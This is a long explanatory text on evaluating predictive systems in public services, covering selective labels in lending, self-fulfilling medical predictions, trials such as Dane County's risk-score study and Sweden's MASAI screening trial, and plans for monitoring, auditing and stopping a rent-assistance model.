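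Kozodoi, Moreira-Matias and Papakonstantinou (2019), in *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring*, warn that a model trained only on accepted applicants performs worse on the whole population of borrowers. Lenders often respond with "reject inference", which *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes as filling in the missing outcomes, for example by extrapolating from approved borrowers. The method needs an assumption about how refused applicants differ from approved ones. A 2004 study by Crook and Banasik, cited in *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026), found that the assumption held only under narrow conditions.

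### Recovering some of the missing outcomes

A lender can recover some of the missing outcomes if its staff differ in how strict they are. Suppose two loan officers each receive 1,000 applications at random. The strict officer approves 500, and 25 of these borrowers default. The lenient one approves 800, and 80 default. If the lenient officer approves everyone the strict one would have approved, then the additional 300 borrowers account for about 80 − 25 = 55 defaults, a rate of 18%. This gives the lender a good idea of how often the additional borrowers would default if the strict officer were slightly less strict.

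The records still contain no outcomes for the 200 applicants whom both officers would refuse. Between 0 and 200 of them would default, so the default rate for all 1,000 applicants is between 8% and 28%. With the strict officer's records alone, the range would have been 2.5% to 52.5%.

Angelova's team relied on similar differences between judges in its bail research. The method depends on near-random assignment, because a lenient officer who receives safer applicants will look better than she is. It is also less reliable if the officers disagree about which applicants are risky, rather than only about how much risk to accept. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes ways to train a model with such data. Some give an exact estimate of the model's errors, and others give only a range. The researchers tested them on 10,459 home loans by hiding some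 of the known outcomes, and the method that gave only a range tended to be more stable.

The lender can also approve a random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse, such as 200 out of 10,000. If 50 of the 200 default, the default rate for all 10,000 is about 25%, give or take six points. This method requires no assumption about the officers, and the sample can include people with scores far below the usual limit. If the lender loses $2,000 on each default, the test costs $100,000, minus the interest from the 150 who repay.

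One lending platform that had been approving 44% of applications approved every application without screening for three weeks, according to *Inclusive FinTech Lending via Contrastive Learning and Domain Adaptation* (2023). This let the researchers test their model on everyone who applied in that period.

Random approval can be unethical even when an organisation can afford it. Someone who can't repay a loan may end up worse off than if she had been refused. A court that released a few high-risk defendants by lottery would learn a lot about its risk score, but it would put other people in danger. An organisation can limit the lottery to cases near the threshold, where a mistake does the least harm, but it then learns little about the other cases.

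### Predictions that change their own outcomes

Loan records are incomplete, but repayment doesn't usually result from the lender's forecast. Medical outcomes often do result from a prediction, because doctors act on it before anyone sees whether it was right.

A hypothetical hospital treats all patients with a certain disease, and 80 of 100 low-risk patients and 40 of 100 high-risk patients survive. A model trained on these records correctly predicts survival rates of 80% and 40%. The treatment is scarce and unpleasant, so the hospital then gives it only to patients whose predicted survival is above 50%. Low-risk patients do as well as before, but without treatment only 10 of 100 high-risk patients survive.

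| | Before the model | After the model |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk patients who survive | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| High-risk patients who survive | 40 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Correct if the model predicts survival above 50% and death below | 140 of 200 (70%) | 170 of 200 (85%) |
| AUC | 0.71 | 0.85 |

Both measures of accuracy improved even though thirty more people died. The AUC, which measures how well the model ranks patients, rose because the two groups' results moved further apart. A hospital that monitored only these figures would think the model had improved.

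A common check would show that the model is no longer calibrated, because it predicted that 40% of the high-risk patients would survive and only 10% did. But hospitals check calibration much less often than the AUC. When they do find poor calibration, they usually retrain the model on recent data. The new model would predict 10%, which is now correct, and doctors would have even more reason to withhold treatment.

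Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, worked out when this happens. They call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after deployment. Their proof assumes that doctors used to treat either everyone or nobody, that the model now leads them to treat one of two groups, and that the mix of patients doesn't change. If doctors treat the patients with the better forecast and the treatment helps both groups, the model is always self-fulfilling. Whether it also does harm depends on what the doctors did before:

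| Who now gets treatment | Who got it before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| patients with a good forecast | everyone | harm | benefit |
| patients with a good forecast | nobody | benefit | harm |
| patients at high risk | everyone | benefit | harm |
| patients at high risk | nobody | harm | benefit |

The inferences in the table hold because only one group's treatment changes. If high-risk patients start getting a drug to prevent heart attacks that nobody got before, a falling AUC means that fewer of those patients are having heart attacks. The model scores worse because it is helping patients, so a hospital would be wrong to withdraw it for poor accuracy. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that this could partly explain disappointing results like those of the Epic Sepsis Model, but they don't show that it does.

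The paper also proves that if a model is calibrated both before and after deployment, it hasn't changed patients' outcomes, because doctors either treat the same patients as before or have changed the treatment only where it has no effect. Poor calibration after deployment therefore isn't necessarily a bad sign, since a model that saves lives will also make its original predictions wrong.

The proof has not been extended to the normal situation, in which doctors already treated some patients and not others. The other evidence comes from simulations, not patients. Harmful models appeared in these simulations without extreme treatment effects, and the AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1. The researchers also give a plausible medical example. Fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones, but patients who have them die sooner. A hospital that reserved palliative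 radiotherapy for patients with the longest expected survival would therefore treat those who benefit least.

A forecast can also fulfil itself without changing the outcome. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes prophecies that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about. If doctors withdraw treatment because they expect a patient to die, and she would have died anyway, the forecast changed only how she died. But the hospital's record of her looks the same as its record of a patient who could have lived, so doctors can't learn from these records which forecasts were right.

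*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced, and looking for patients who were treated despite a poor forecast. This helps only partly, because doctors who treat these patients probably have a reason, such as a patient who seems unusually strong. Their results may therefore overstate how well untreated patients with similar forecasts would have done with treatment.

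### Performative prediction

Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt gave the general theory in 2020 and called it performative prediction. Unlike in ordinary machine learning, the data depend on the model, because people act on its predictions. Retraining on the new data changes the model, which changes the data again. A model is performatively stable if it is the best predictor of the data that result from its use, so that retraining leaves it unchanged.

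Stability is no guarantee of a good result. Suppose the hospital lowers its threshold and treats anyone with a predicted survival above 30%. Two different predictions for the high-risk group are now stable:

| Prediction | What doctors do | Patients who survive | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | treat | 40% | 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 |
| 10% | withhold treatment | 10% | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 |

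Each model's predictions come true exactly, so each is perfectly calibrated on its own data. The hospital might end up with the second model by buying it from a hospital that doesn't treat such patients. If it then compared the two models by their prediction errors after deployment, it would prefer the second, because deaths are easier to predict when nearly everyone dies. The theory also defines a performatively optimal model, which has the smallest average loss on the data it creates. If the loss measures only prediction error, this model can be deadly too.

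Once a model has excluded a group from a treatment, a hospital may also fail to notice that the treatment has improved. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical model for ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to a patient's blood outside the body. The hospital doesn't offer ECMO to patients with a predicted survival below 10%, which might include people who have had a stem-cell transplant. If the technology then improves enough to save many of them, the hospital's records won't show it, because, as with the lender's rejected applicants, none of these patients receive it.

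Old data can also make a model overestimate today's risk, because organisations have since adopted measures that reduce it. Raji and colleagues mention these "zombie predictions". For example, if a court starts sending defendants text reminders, a model trained on earlier cases may predict too many missed hearings.

Raji and colleagues recommend predicting the outcome under each possible decision instead of a single risk. For the high-risk patients, the model would predict a 40% chance of survival with treatment and 10% without. Seeing both numbers gives a doctor a clear reason to treat. A doctor who sees only the 40% may conclude that treatment is futile. These predictions also remain correct when the hospital changes its policy, as long as the treatment and the patients stay the same. But the hospital used to treat everyone, so its records only show the survival rate with treatment.

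## Measuring whether a deployed system improves outcomes

Suppose a city's rent fund used to award grants first-come, first-served, and its 500 grants prevented 100 evictions a year. The city then bought a predictive model, gave the same number of grants to the tenants with the highest scores, and prevented 130 evictions a year. The effect of the grants is now 130 prevented evictions, or 0.26 per grant. The effect of the model is only the additional 30, because the city would have made 500 grants without it.

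The effect of a system is the difference between people's outcomes when an organisation works with the system and their outcomes when it works without it. For each of the 900 qualifying tenants, let Y(with) be 1 if she would be evicted when the city uses the model and 0 if not, and let Y(without) be the same when the city doesn't use it. The average treatment effect, where the "treatment" is using the system, is

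E[Y(with) − Y(without)].

It is the average difference in evictions across all 900 tenants, including those who get the same decision either way. Here it is −30/900, which means the eviction rate is 3.3 percentage points lower.

Raji and colleagues point out that telling someone a risk is 80% can't improve an outcome unless it changes what they do. Let D(with) be 1 if a tenant gets a grant when the city uses the model, let D(without) be the same for order of arrival, and let τ be the change that a grant makes to her outcome. If the model affects tenants only through the grants, then

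effect of the system = E[(D(with) − D(without)) × τ].

The bracketed term is zero for every tenant whose decision stays the same. A model that predicted every eviction perfectly would therefore have no effect if the city could afford to pay everyone. It would also have no effect if the grants didn't work, or if the tenants it moved up the list would benefit from a grant exactly as much as those it moved down.

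A trial can measure the effect of an intervention without measuring the effect of the system that selects people for it. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish trial in which an AI tool selected the 6.9% of women with the highest scores among those whose mammograms had looked clear. The researchers then randomly chose which of the women who agreed to take part would get an MRI scan. This can show what MRI does for women the tool selects, but not whether the tool selects better than another method would.

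The comparison also depends on what the organisation would use instead of the system, usually manual rules or staff judgement, or perhaps a different model. It should include the system's cost too. If the city's model costs $100,000 a year, the city can fund 50 fewer grants. The remaining 450 would prevent 450 × 0.26 = 117 evictions, so the gain would be 17 rather than 30.

Evaluators have several ways to estimate the effect. The table lists them roughly from weakest to strongest.

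| Design | What it compares | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running | predictions with later outcomes, while staff work as before | needs outside evidence on how well the help works |
| Before and after | outcomes before the system with outcomes after it | nothing else that matters changed |
| Score threshold | people just above a cut-off with people just below it | the two groups are otherwise alike |
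| Staged rollout | sites that have the system with sites still waiting for it | without the system, both would have changed by the same amount |
| Randomised trial | groups that a lottery assigned to work with or without the system | staff followed the lottery, and one group's treatment didn't affect the other |

### Silent running in Allegheny County

In silent running, or shadow mode, a model makes predictions about current cases but staff don't act on them. *Preventing Eviction-Caused Homelessness through ML-Informed Distribution of Rental Assistance* (Vajiac, Frey and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial of this in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The county normally helped applicants in the order they applied. The model instead ranked everyone facing eviction by their risk of using shelters or other homelessness services within 12 months.

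In September 2022 the researchers listed the 100 people with the highest risk, and the county did not change its usual practice. By August 2023, 22 of them had used homelessness services, compared with a usual rate of about 2% among tenants facing eviction. With only 100 people, the true rate among those the model ranks as highest risk could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 31%, which is still far above 2%.

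Silent running is a harder test than held-out data because nobody knows the outcomes yet. The researchers had already found one case of data leakage, where information from the future gets into the training data. Whether a person's age was on file seemed to predict homelessness only because some people's ages were added to the records when they later turned to social services.

The model could find tenants at high risk, since 22 of the 100 used homelessness services, but that result doesn't establish how many of the 22 rental assistance would have kept out of shelters. Four of the 12 people who received assistance used homelessness services, compared with 18 of the other 88. This doesn't mean the assistance did harm, because the group of 12 is very small and the county didn't choose them at random. The count of 22 also leaves out people who lost their homes but slept in a car or on a friend's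 sofa.

There is good evidence from elsewhere that such assistance works. Vajiac and colleagues cite a Chicago study in which people who phoned for help on days when money was available were 76% less likely to become homeless in the next six months than people who phoned when it wasn't. But the model selects different people, who were about 100 times as likely as other tenants facing eviction to have had a recent mental health crisis. The county's human services director, Erin Dalton, says in Data-Smart City Solutions' *Data-Driven Models for Eviction Prevention* that people at very high risk probably need more than money.

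Even so, the model might do more good than the waiting list. In tests on past data, about 20 of every 100 people the model selected became homeless, compared with 3 of every 100 selected by a rule that approximates the waiting list. If assistance prevented 76% of homelessness in the waiting-list group, it would help 2.3 of every 100 people, and it would help as many in the model's group by preventing 11% of homelessness. That is a good reason to try the model, though 15 of every 100 people selected by a simple rule, which ranks people by how recently they were homeless, also became homeless.

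Switching would also move money between groups. More than 80% of the people who received assistance in one period had never been homeless before. The model found 55% of those who became homeless again but only 4% of those who became homeless for the first time.

Data-Smart City Solutions reports early success from a later pilot, in which many people who received assistance still had stable housing. This is weak evidence without a comparison group, since 70 of the 88 people who received no assistance in the silent run also stayed out of homelessness services for the year.

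### The Epic Sepsis Model

The 2021 external validation of the Epic Sepsis Model gives similar evidence, since it compared the model's alerts with what happened to patients. The model missed 67% of sepsis patients and alerted on 18% of all patients. If 70 of 1,000 patients developed sepsis, it would alert on 180 patients, of whom only about 23 would have sepsis, so a nurse would answer roughly eight alerts for every real case. Raji and colleagues report that the false alarms led to distrust and alert fatigue, which makes staff less likely to act even on correct alerts.

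Poor accuracy and a poor chance of benefit therefore went together here, but the validation didn't compare survival with and without the alerts. A model that found a third of sepsis patients could save more lives than one that found 90%, if the first found patients doctors would have overlooked and the second found only patients they were already treating.

One bad model isn't evidence against sepsis alerts in general. Liu and colleagues mention another early-warning system that increased treatment, and one whose introduction was followed by lower mortality in before-and-after comparisons.

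### Before and after, and the problem of who takes part

A before-and-after comparison is cheap because the organisation usually has the records already. Its weakness is that

change in outcomes = effect of the system + effect of everything else that changed.

Courts often adopt pretrial risk scores together with other reforms. Liu and colleagues report that pretrial detention in New Jersey fell by 67% after the state began using risk scores widely in 2017, but they warn that the scores' effect is hard to separate from wider changes in how prosecutors work. MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* measured the combined effects of a new score and related policy changes in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina. The county had previously used a different risk assessment, so the baseline was another tool rather than no tool. These results can help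 a county that plans to copy the whole reform, but they are less useful to one that only wants to buy the score.

Comparing participants with non-participants over the same period avoids mistaking changes over time for the programme's effect, but it creates a different problem. Los Angeles County uses a predictive model to find people at high risk of homelessness and offers them money and support. California Policy Lab's *Early Outcomes from the Los Angeles County Homelessness Prevention Unit* reports that participants in a pilot of this programme were 71% less likely than similar people who didn't enrol to enter a shelter or have contact with street outreach teams within 18 months.

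Wave Publication's *Los Angeles homelessness prevention program shows mixed results in early study* reports that the study compared 335 people who enrolled with 1,285 who didn't. Staff had to reach people before they could enrol, and people already in crisis may not answer the phone. So some of the 71% probably reflects who enrolled rather than the programme's effect. Researchers expect to finish a randomised trial of the programme in 2027.

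### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Wisconsin has scored students' risk of dropping out since 2012. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) examined the predictions for about 215,000 eighth graders. The model ranked students by risk fairly well, with an AUC of 0.80. About 97% of students labeled low risk graduated on time, compared with fewer than 70% of those labeled high risk.

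To find out whether the labels helped, the researchers compared students just above and just below the threshold for the high-risk label, a method economists call a regression discontinuity design. The software estimates a student's chance of graduating on time, adds a margin of about three percentage points, and gives the high-risk label if the result is below 78.5%. A student at 78.4% is almost identical to one at 78.6%, except that the first is labeled high-risk and the second moderate-risk. The researchers took the 1,888 students within one point of the threshold, fitted a straight line to the graduation rates on each side, and measured the gap between the lines at 78.5%.

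The high-risk label raised on-time graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.0 to 11.6. An effect of five points would be impressive, but the data are also compatible with no effect or a small harmful one. The study had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the true effect was nearly ten points or more, so its failure to detect one isn't strong evidence that the labels are useless.

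The design estimates the label's effect only for students near the threshold, so it can't show what the label does for a student far from it, such as one with a 30% chance of graduating. It also compares two labels within the system, rather than outcomes with and without the system, so it can't establish whether Wisconsin should have the system at all.

The gap at the threshold can also mislead if counsellors have limited time. Suppose a counsellor moves an hour a week from a moderate-risk student to a high-risk one, which raises the high-risk student's chance of graduating by 2.5 percentage points and lowers the other's by the same amount. The gap would be five points, even though the expected number of graduates hadn't changed.

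Perdomo and colleagues suggest that schools may lack the guidance and resources to turn a warning into effective help. The state recommends that schools start with high-risk students but doesn't require it, and the kind of help varies between schools. Among districts that used the system, how often they logged on didn't seem to explain the results.

Other trials also suggest that the help matters more than the warning. In a US Department of Education trial, about half of 73 schools introduced a warning system. After a year, those schools had slightly less chronic absence, but suspensions and low grades hadn't changed. In a six-year randomised trial, an advising programme that used student data raised graduation rates at Georgia State University by 7 percentage points, according to Liu and colleagues. The programme combined data with advising, so the trial can't show how much of the gain came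 from the data.

Wisconsin might not need individual scores. Five schools account for 10% of the state's dropouts, and Perdomo and colleagues argue that choosing students for help by the characteristics of their schools and districts would work just as well. It would also avoid a flaw they found in the scores. Among students with the same 80% chance of graduating, white students had scores of around 0.35 and non-white students scores closer to 0.6, so a school that followed the ranking would help the white students first. The researchers caution that their argument may not apply where there is less segregation between districts or a different social make-up.

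### Staged rollout

If an organisation has several offices and plans to introduce a system in all of them, it can do so a few offices at a time. The offices still waiting show what would have happened without it. Suppose the rent fund starts using its model in the northern offices in January and in the southern ones in July. By June, the eviction rate among northern applicants has fallen from 30% to 24%, while the southern rate has fallen from 32% to 29% without the model. The estimated effect is

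(24 − 30) − (29 − 32) = −3 percentage points.

A simple before-and-after comparison would have attributed all six points to the model. The estimate is still wrong if the largest employer in the north happened to hire 500 people that spring. Choosing the order in which offices start by lottery helps, as does having more than two groups of offices. Managers often prefer to start with the most enthusiastic office, but its staff might have improved without the model.

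Every office eventually gets the system, so this design is easier to defend to staff and applicants than one that leaves some offices out permanently. But the comparison ends when the last office starts using it, which may be too early to see effects that take years. The southern staff may also hear about the model and start copying its choices, which would make the measured effect too small.

### Risk scores before trial

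A randomised trial removes most of these problems, because random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, even in ways that nobody recorded. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) analyses such a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges decided whether to release people who had been arrested on a signed promise to return to court or to require cash bail.

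The trial tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which scores the risk of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. Judges received the scores and a recommendation for cases with even case numbers, and decided without them for cases with odd numbers. The preliminary data cover 1,891 cases, each followed for 12 months. The percentages and intervals below are simple calculations from the published counts.

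| | Without scores (943 cases) | With scores (948 cases) | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released on a signature | 74.8% | 74.4% | −0.4 (−4.3 to 3.5) |
| Missed court | 29.3% | 29.7% | +0.5 (−3.6 to 4.6) |
| New crime | 28.0% | 27.3% | −0.7 (−4.7 to 3.4) |
| New violent crime | 5.2% | 6.3% | +1.1 (−1.0 to 3.2) |

The scores had little overall effect on decisions, so they had little chance to affect anything else. The small overall change may hide changes in opposite directions. When judges had the scores, they released 84% of women on a signature, up from 79% without them, and 72% of men, down from 74%. Imai and colleagues call the evidence of such differences only suggestive. The trial was also too small to rule out modest effects. It could not have reliably detected a three-point drop in missed court dates, which the county would have wanted to know about.

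One likely reason for the weak response is that the scores gave judges little new information. The scores are based on age and criminal history, which judges already knew, and judges also had a police account of the arrest and sometimes information about the person's job and family. The same judges may also have handled cases both with and without scores. If seeing the scores changed how they judged risk, they would have judged the odd-numbered cases, which had no scores, differently too, and this would shrink the measured effect.

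In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael and Greiner (2024) later used the trial to test whether the scores made cash bail decisions more accurate, and found that they did not. Replacing the judge with the score's recommendation, or with a large language model, gave worse results than the judge alone.

This seems to contradict the finding by Angelova's team that 90% of judges did worse than an algorithm. But the team compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, which tests only how well each ranks defendants. A tool can rank defendants well and still recommend cash bail for too many of them, and Imai and colleagues found signs that the PSA's recommendations were unnecessarily severe. The two studies also covered different courts. Dyevre (2026) reviews the wider literature in *Man and Machine* and concludes that tools like these have changed judges'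 pretrial and sentencing decisions only modestly, if at all.

### AI-supported breast screening

The MASAI trial in Sweden had a much more encouraging result. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram there. Researchers randomly assigned women to this standard reading or to reading with AI support. The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read those with scores up to 9 and two read those with a 10.

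The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports an early analysis of 80,033 women that was inconclusive about whether AI support increased cancer detection. The detection rate was 6.1 per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.1 with standard reading, a ratio of 1.2 (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 1.5). False positives were 1.5% in both groups. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, reports later figures of 6.4 cancers per 1,000 with AI support and 5.0 with standard reading, along with a 44% reduction in the radiologists' reading workload.

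Some cancers would never have caused symptoms, so finding more cancers isn't necessarily a benefit. A better measure is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one. If AI support finds dangerous cancers that radiologists would have missed, this number should fall. It was 12% lower with AI support, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers designed the trial to show non-inferiority, meaning that AI support is not worse than standard reading by more than a set margin. Non-inferiority would already be a good result, because AI support cuts the reading work by almost half.

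The panel also reports that sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, rose by 6.7 percentage points. Together, the figures imply about 1.8 interval cancers per 1,000 women with standard reading and 1.6 with AI support. So AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening but prevented only about 0.2 interval cancers. The rest might have turned up at a later screening, or never. The panel believes the extra detection is a real benefit because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and hadn't spread to the lymph nodes. This is plausible, but confirming it would require figures on treatment and deaths.

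Accuracy was more useful here than in Wisconsin or Dane County because the score led directly to action. It determined how many radiologists looked at a mammogram, the clinic had radiologists available, and doctors already had effective treatments for the cancers they found. A Wisconsin counsellor who receives a list of high-risk students still has to find the time to help them and work out what would help.

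### Objections to trials

One objection to trials is that software changes faster than researchers can finish them. MASAI used version 1.7 of its AI model, which has since reached version 2.1. Researchers can partly address this by running both versions on old cases. In Norwegian data, the newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 87.1% for the older one, but the two did about equally well on interval cancers. So MASAI's results probably still apply to the newer version. The same assumption would be riskier for an AI agent whose new language model takes different actions.

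Trials can also give some results early. Missed court dates take months to count, but judges' decisions are available the same day. If a system hasn't changed anyone's decisions after a few hundred cases, the organisation already has good reason to look at how staff use it.

Cost is a more serious problem for small organisations, mainly because modest effects require large numbers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of δ in an outcome with an average rate of p, a simple trial needs about

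n = 16 × p × (1 − p) / δ²

people in each group. To detect a fall in evictions from 30% to 27%, the rent fund would need about 3,600 tenants per group, or eight years of applicants. It would have to join with other cities or rely on their results. Running the lottery itself can be cheap, as Dane County showed by using the last digit of the case number. Most of the expense is in collecting the outcomes, which a responsible organisation should want anyway.

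The ethical objection is strongest when a trial would deny people help they would otherwise get. Vajiac and colleagues planned a trial for Allegheny County that would randomly refuse assistance to some people on both the model's list and the existing one. They recognised that this would take money from eligible applicants, and considered using days when funding had run out as a natural comparison, as the Chicago researchers had.

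A trial of the system needn't withhold any help. The county could randomly divide all tenants facing eviction into two halves and give each half the same number of grants, allocated by the waiting list in one and by the model in the other. It would pay as many people as before, and some would go without in any case because there isn't enough money for everyone. However, most tenants would get nothing under either method, so the trial would need many more people to detect a difference. It would also show only which method works better, not how much the grants help.

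Some trials would still be wrong. HMRC couldn't withhold Child Benefit from eligible families for a trial, because those families have a right to it. It is also hard to justify assigning people to a method when there is already strong evidence that another is better. But organisations often feel sure of a system based only on its accuracy, and Wisconsin and Dane County show that accuracy can be weak evidence that a system improves outcomes.

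Deploying a system without a trial is an experiment without a comparison group. In a federal survey, 52% of respondents said they had some kind of dropout warning system by the 2014–15 school year, and staff have spent time on these systems ever since. Wisconsin had used its own for about a decade before researchers published the first large study of its long-term effects. At the same time, they reported that its scores could put white students ahead of equally at-risk classmates.

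Dane County ran a trial but didn't wait for the results. In January 2020, it began giving judges the scores in all eligible cases where the defendant was in custody, according to a county memo, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019). The final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), arrived four years later. The county could have kept randomizing cases until then at almost no cost, which would have given it four more years of cases to compare.

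## Monitoring outcomes in operation

Suppose the city ran a good trial and found that using the rent fund's model prevented 30 more evictions a year than helping applicants in order of arrival. That result applies to one version of the model, one year's applicants and the courts as they worked at the time. If any of these changes, the result may no longer hold.

One reason is drift, a change after deployment in the cases, the data or the link between data and outcomes. The rent fund could experience all three:

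- The cases change. A factory closes, and many applicants are now behind on their rent for the first time.
- The data change. The court starts publishing hearing dates a week later than before, so the files of many tenants with a hearing don't show one.
- The link changes. The court halves the time between filing and eviction, so a tenant who is two months behind is in more danger than someone with the same record was last year.

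People also change what they do. During the trial, caseworkers may have phoned every tenant before paying, and the calls may have produced some of the benefit. If managers later drop the calls to save time, results could get worse even if the model stays the same. Landlords may learn that tenants with a court date get paid first, and file eviction papers earlier. A court date then becomes a less reliable sign of risk, and some tenants acquire a court record they would otherwise have avoided. The council may also raise the income limit, or a supplier may replace the language model inside an agent.

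Worse results don't always mean a worse system, though. Say 80% of paid tenants are low-risk and 15% of them lose their homes despite the grant, while 40% of the high-risk ones do. The overall rate is

0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 40% = 20%.

If half of next year's paid tenants are high-risk, the overall rate rises to 27.5%, even if the rate for each kind of tenant stays the same. The city can avoid a false alarm by applying next year's two rates to this year's mix of tenants.

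### Four levels of monitoring

An organisation can monitor the software, the inputs, the decisions and the outcomes. A fault at one level may not show at the others. For example, suppose that until March a landlord who received the full arrears had to drop the eviction case. From April, a new law lets landlords continue the case if the tenant has paid late three times in a year.

| Level | What the city measures | Grants from January to March | Grants from April to June |
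|---|---|---|---|
| Software | failed payments | none | none |
| Inputs | blank or impossible entries | 1% | 1% |
| Decisions | share of applications paid | 42% | 42% |
| Decisions | errors in random audits | 2% | 2% |
| Outcomes | paid tenants who lost their homes within six months | 20% | 35% |

The software pays the right amounts to the right landlords, and auditors who check the files find that the grants follow the council's rule. But many landlords now take the money and evict the tenant anyway, which only the last figure in the table shows.

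Monitoring outcomes alone would also be a mistake. The eviction figures for April's grants aren't complete until October, whereas a payment failure shows up the same day. Outcomes don't show which part of the process went wrong, either.

### A monitoring plan for the rent fund

In a hypothetical year, 1,200 people apply. The fund pays 500, turns away 400 eligible applicants because the money has run out, and refuses 300 as ineligible. Six months after each decision, the city should look up all 1,200 in the court's eviction records, not just the 500 the fund paid.

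Staff can also learn from outcomes among the other 700. If evictions rise both among tenants who received grants and among those who didn't, the cause is probably something in the town rather than the fund, although the gap between the groups doesn't measure the grants' effect. If the 300 ineligible applicants lose their homes as often as the tenants who qualified but received no grant, the eligibility rule isn't separating people in danger from people who are safe. Court records miss tenants who move out before a judgment, so staff should also phone a random sample from each group.

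Next, the city needs early indicators, which are measurements linked to the outcome but available sooner. For the rent fund, a good one is whether the court closes the eviction case within 30 days of payment. The fund pays about 42 tenants a month. If the court normally closes 85% of their cases in that time, it would close about 36. If the new law cut that to 60%, it would close about 25, and the city would see the drop by the end of May instead of October. Once a year, the city should check that tenants whose cases closed kept their homes more often than those whose cases stayed open.

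The city should also break the results down by group, which requires enough cases in each. Suppose 20% of applicants use a translated form. The city audits 150 of their applications and 150 others, and finds 15 errors (10%) in the first group and 3 (2%) in the second. Simply pooling the audits gives 18 errors in 300, or 6%, which is too high because translated forms make up half the audits but only a fifth of the applications. The correct estimate is

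0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%.

### How much an audit can show

In a random audit, a caseworker collects the facts again for a randomly chosen application and decides it without seeing the software's answer. The sample must include refusals. If 300 audits find no errors, the error rate could still be about 1%. To see why, let p be the true error rate. The chance of finding no errors in n audits is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the 95% upper bound is the p that makes this chance 5%:

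(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 0.99%.

If an audit of n randomly sampled decisions finds no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is approximately 3/n. For a group with only 30 audited decisions, the error rate could therefore still be about 10%. Even a 1% error rate would mean 10,000 wrong decisions a year in a system that makes a million. The bound covers only errors that the auditor can recognise, so a caseworker who audits decisions by correctly applying a bad rule will not detect the problem.

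To detect a rise in the error rate from p₀ to p₁, the city needs about

n = [1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

audits. The 1.645 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real rise at 80%. For a rise from 2% to 4%, n is about 390, and the city should raise the alarm if it finds 13 or more errors. At 25 audits a month, that takes almost 16 months. Even if the city audited every application, it would need about four. A rise from 2% to 10% needs only about 40 audits, or less than two months' work. A fund of this size can therefore find a serious fault fairly quickly, but a doubling from a low rate may go unnoticed for more than a year.

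More frequent tests create more false alarms. If the city ran a separate 5% test every quarter for three years, it would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm even if nothing changed. It can deal with this by using a low threshold for investigating and a high one for stopping:

| Signal | Investigate | Stop |
|---|---|---|
| Random audits | 3 errors in a block of 40 | 5 errors in a block of 40 |
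| Eviction cases closed within 30 days of payment | below 75% in a month | below 65% in a month |
| Paid tenants who lost their homes within six months | above 27% in a quarter | above 31% in a quarter |
| Payment to an account that isn't the landlord's | not applicable | one case |

With a true error rate of 2%, the audits would trigger a needless investigation about once every three years and a needless stop about once a century. The tradeoff is that necessary stops would take longer. If the error rate jumped to 10%, a block of 40 would trigger an investigation 78% of the time but a stop only 37% of the time.

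### Stopping the system and correcting past decisions

A threshold is of little use unless someone acts on it. The city should name one person who can stop the software without asking permission, and a deputy to cover holidays. That person shouldn't be a manager whose performance depends on how many applications the software processes. The city also needs a fallback, such as caseworkers who can handle applications in order of arrival. A partial stop is often enough. If the software is wrongly refusing people, the city can suspend automatic refusals and keep paying everyone the software approves.

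Then it has to deal with the decisions already made. Suppose an update in March causes the software to treat fortnightly wages as weekly, which doubles some tenants' incomes, and an audit reveals this in September. The city could proceed as follows:

1. Find the first affected decision from the record of software versions.
2. Run all 600 decisions since then through the corrected software. This shows that it wrongly refused 45 tenants.
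3. Work out who would have received money. Under order of arrival, the fund would have paid 25 of the 45.
4. Contact all 45, including those who never complained, and explain what happened.
5. Pay those of the 25 who still need the grant, and find another remedy for the rest. A tenant who has already lost her home may need a deposit for a new one.

At $1,700 each, 25 late grants would cost $42,500. The original money went to other tenants who also qualified, and it would be unfair to ask for it back, so the city needs a reserve.

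Running old cases again works only if the city kept the inputs and the software version for each decision. If a case was missing a fact, the new run will lack it too, so staff would have to contact the applicant. An agent may give a different answer on the second run even without a fault, so the city needs a log of what the agent did the first time.

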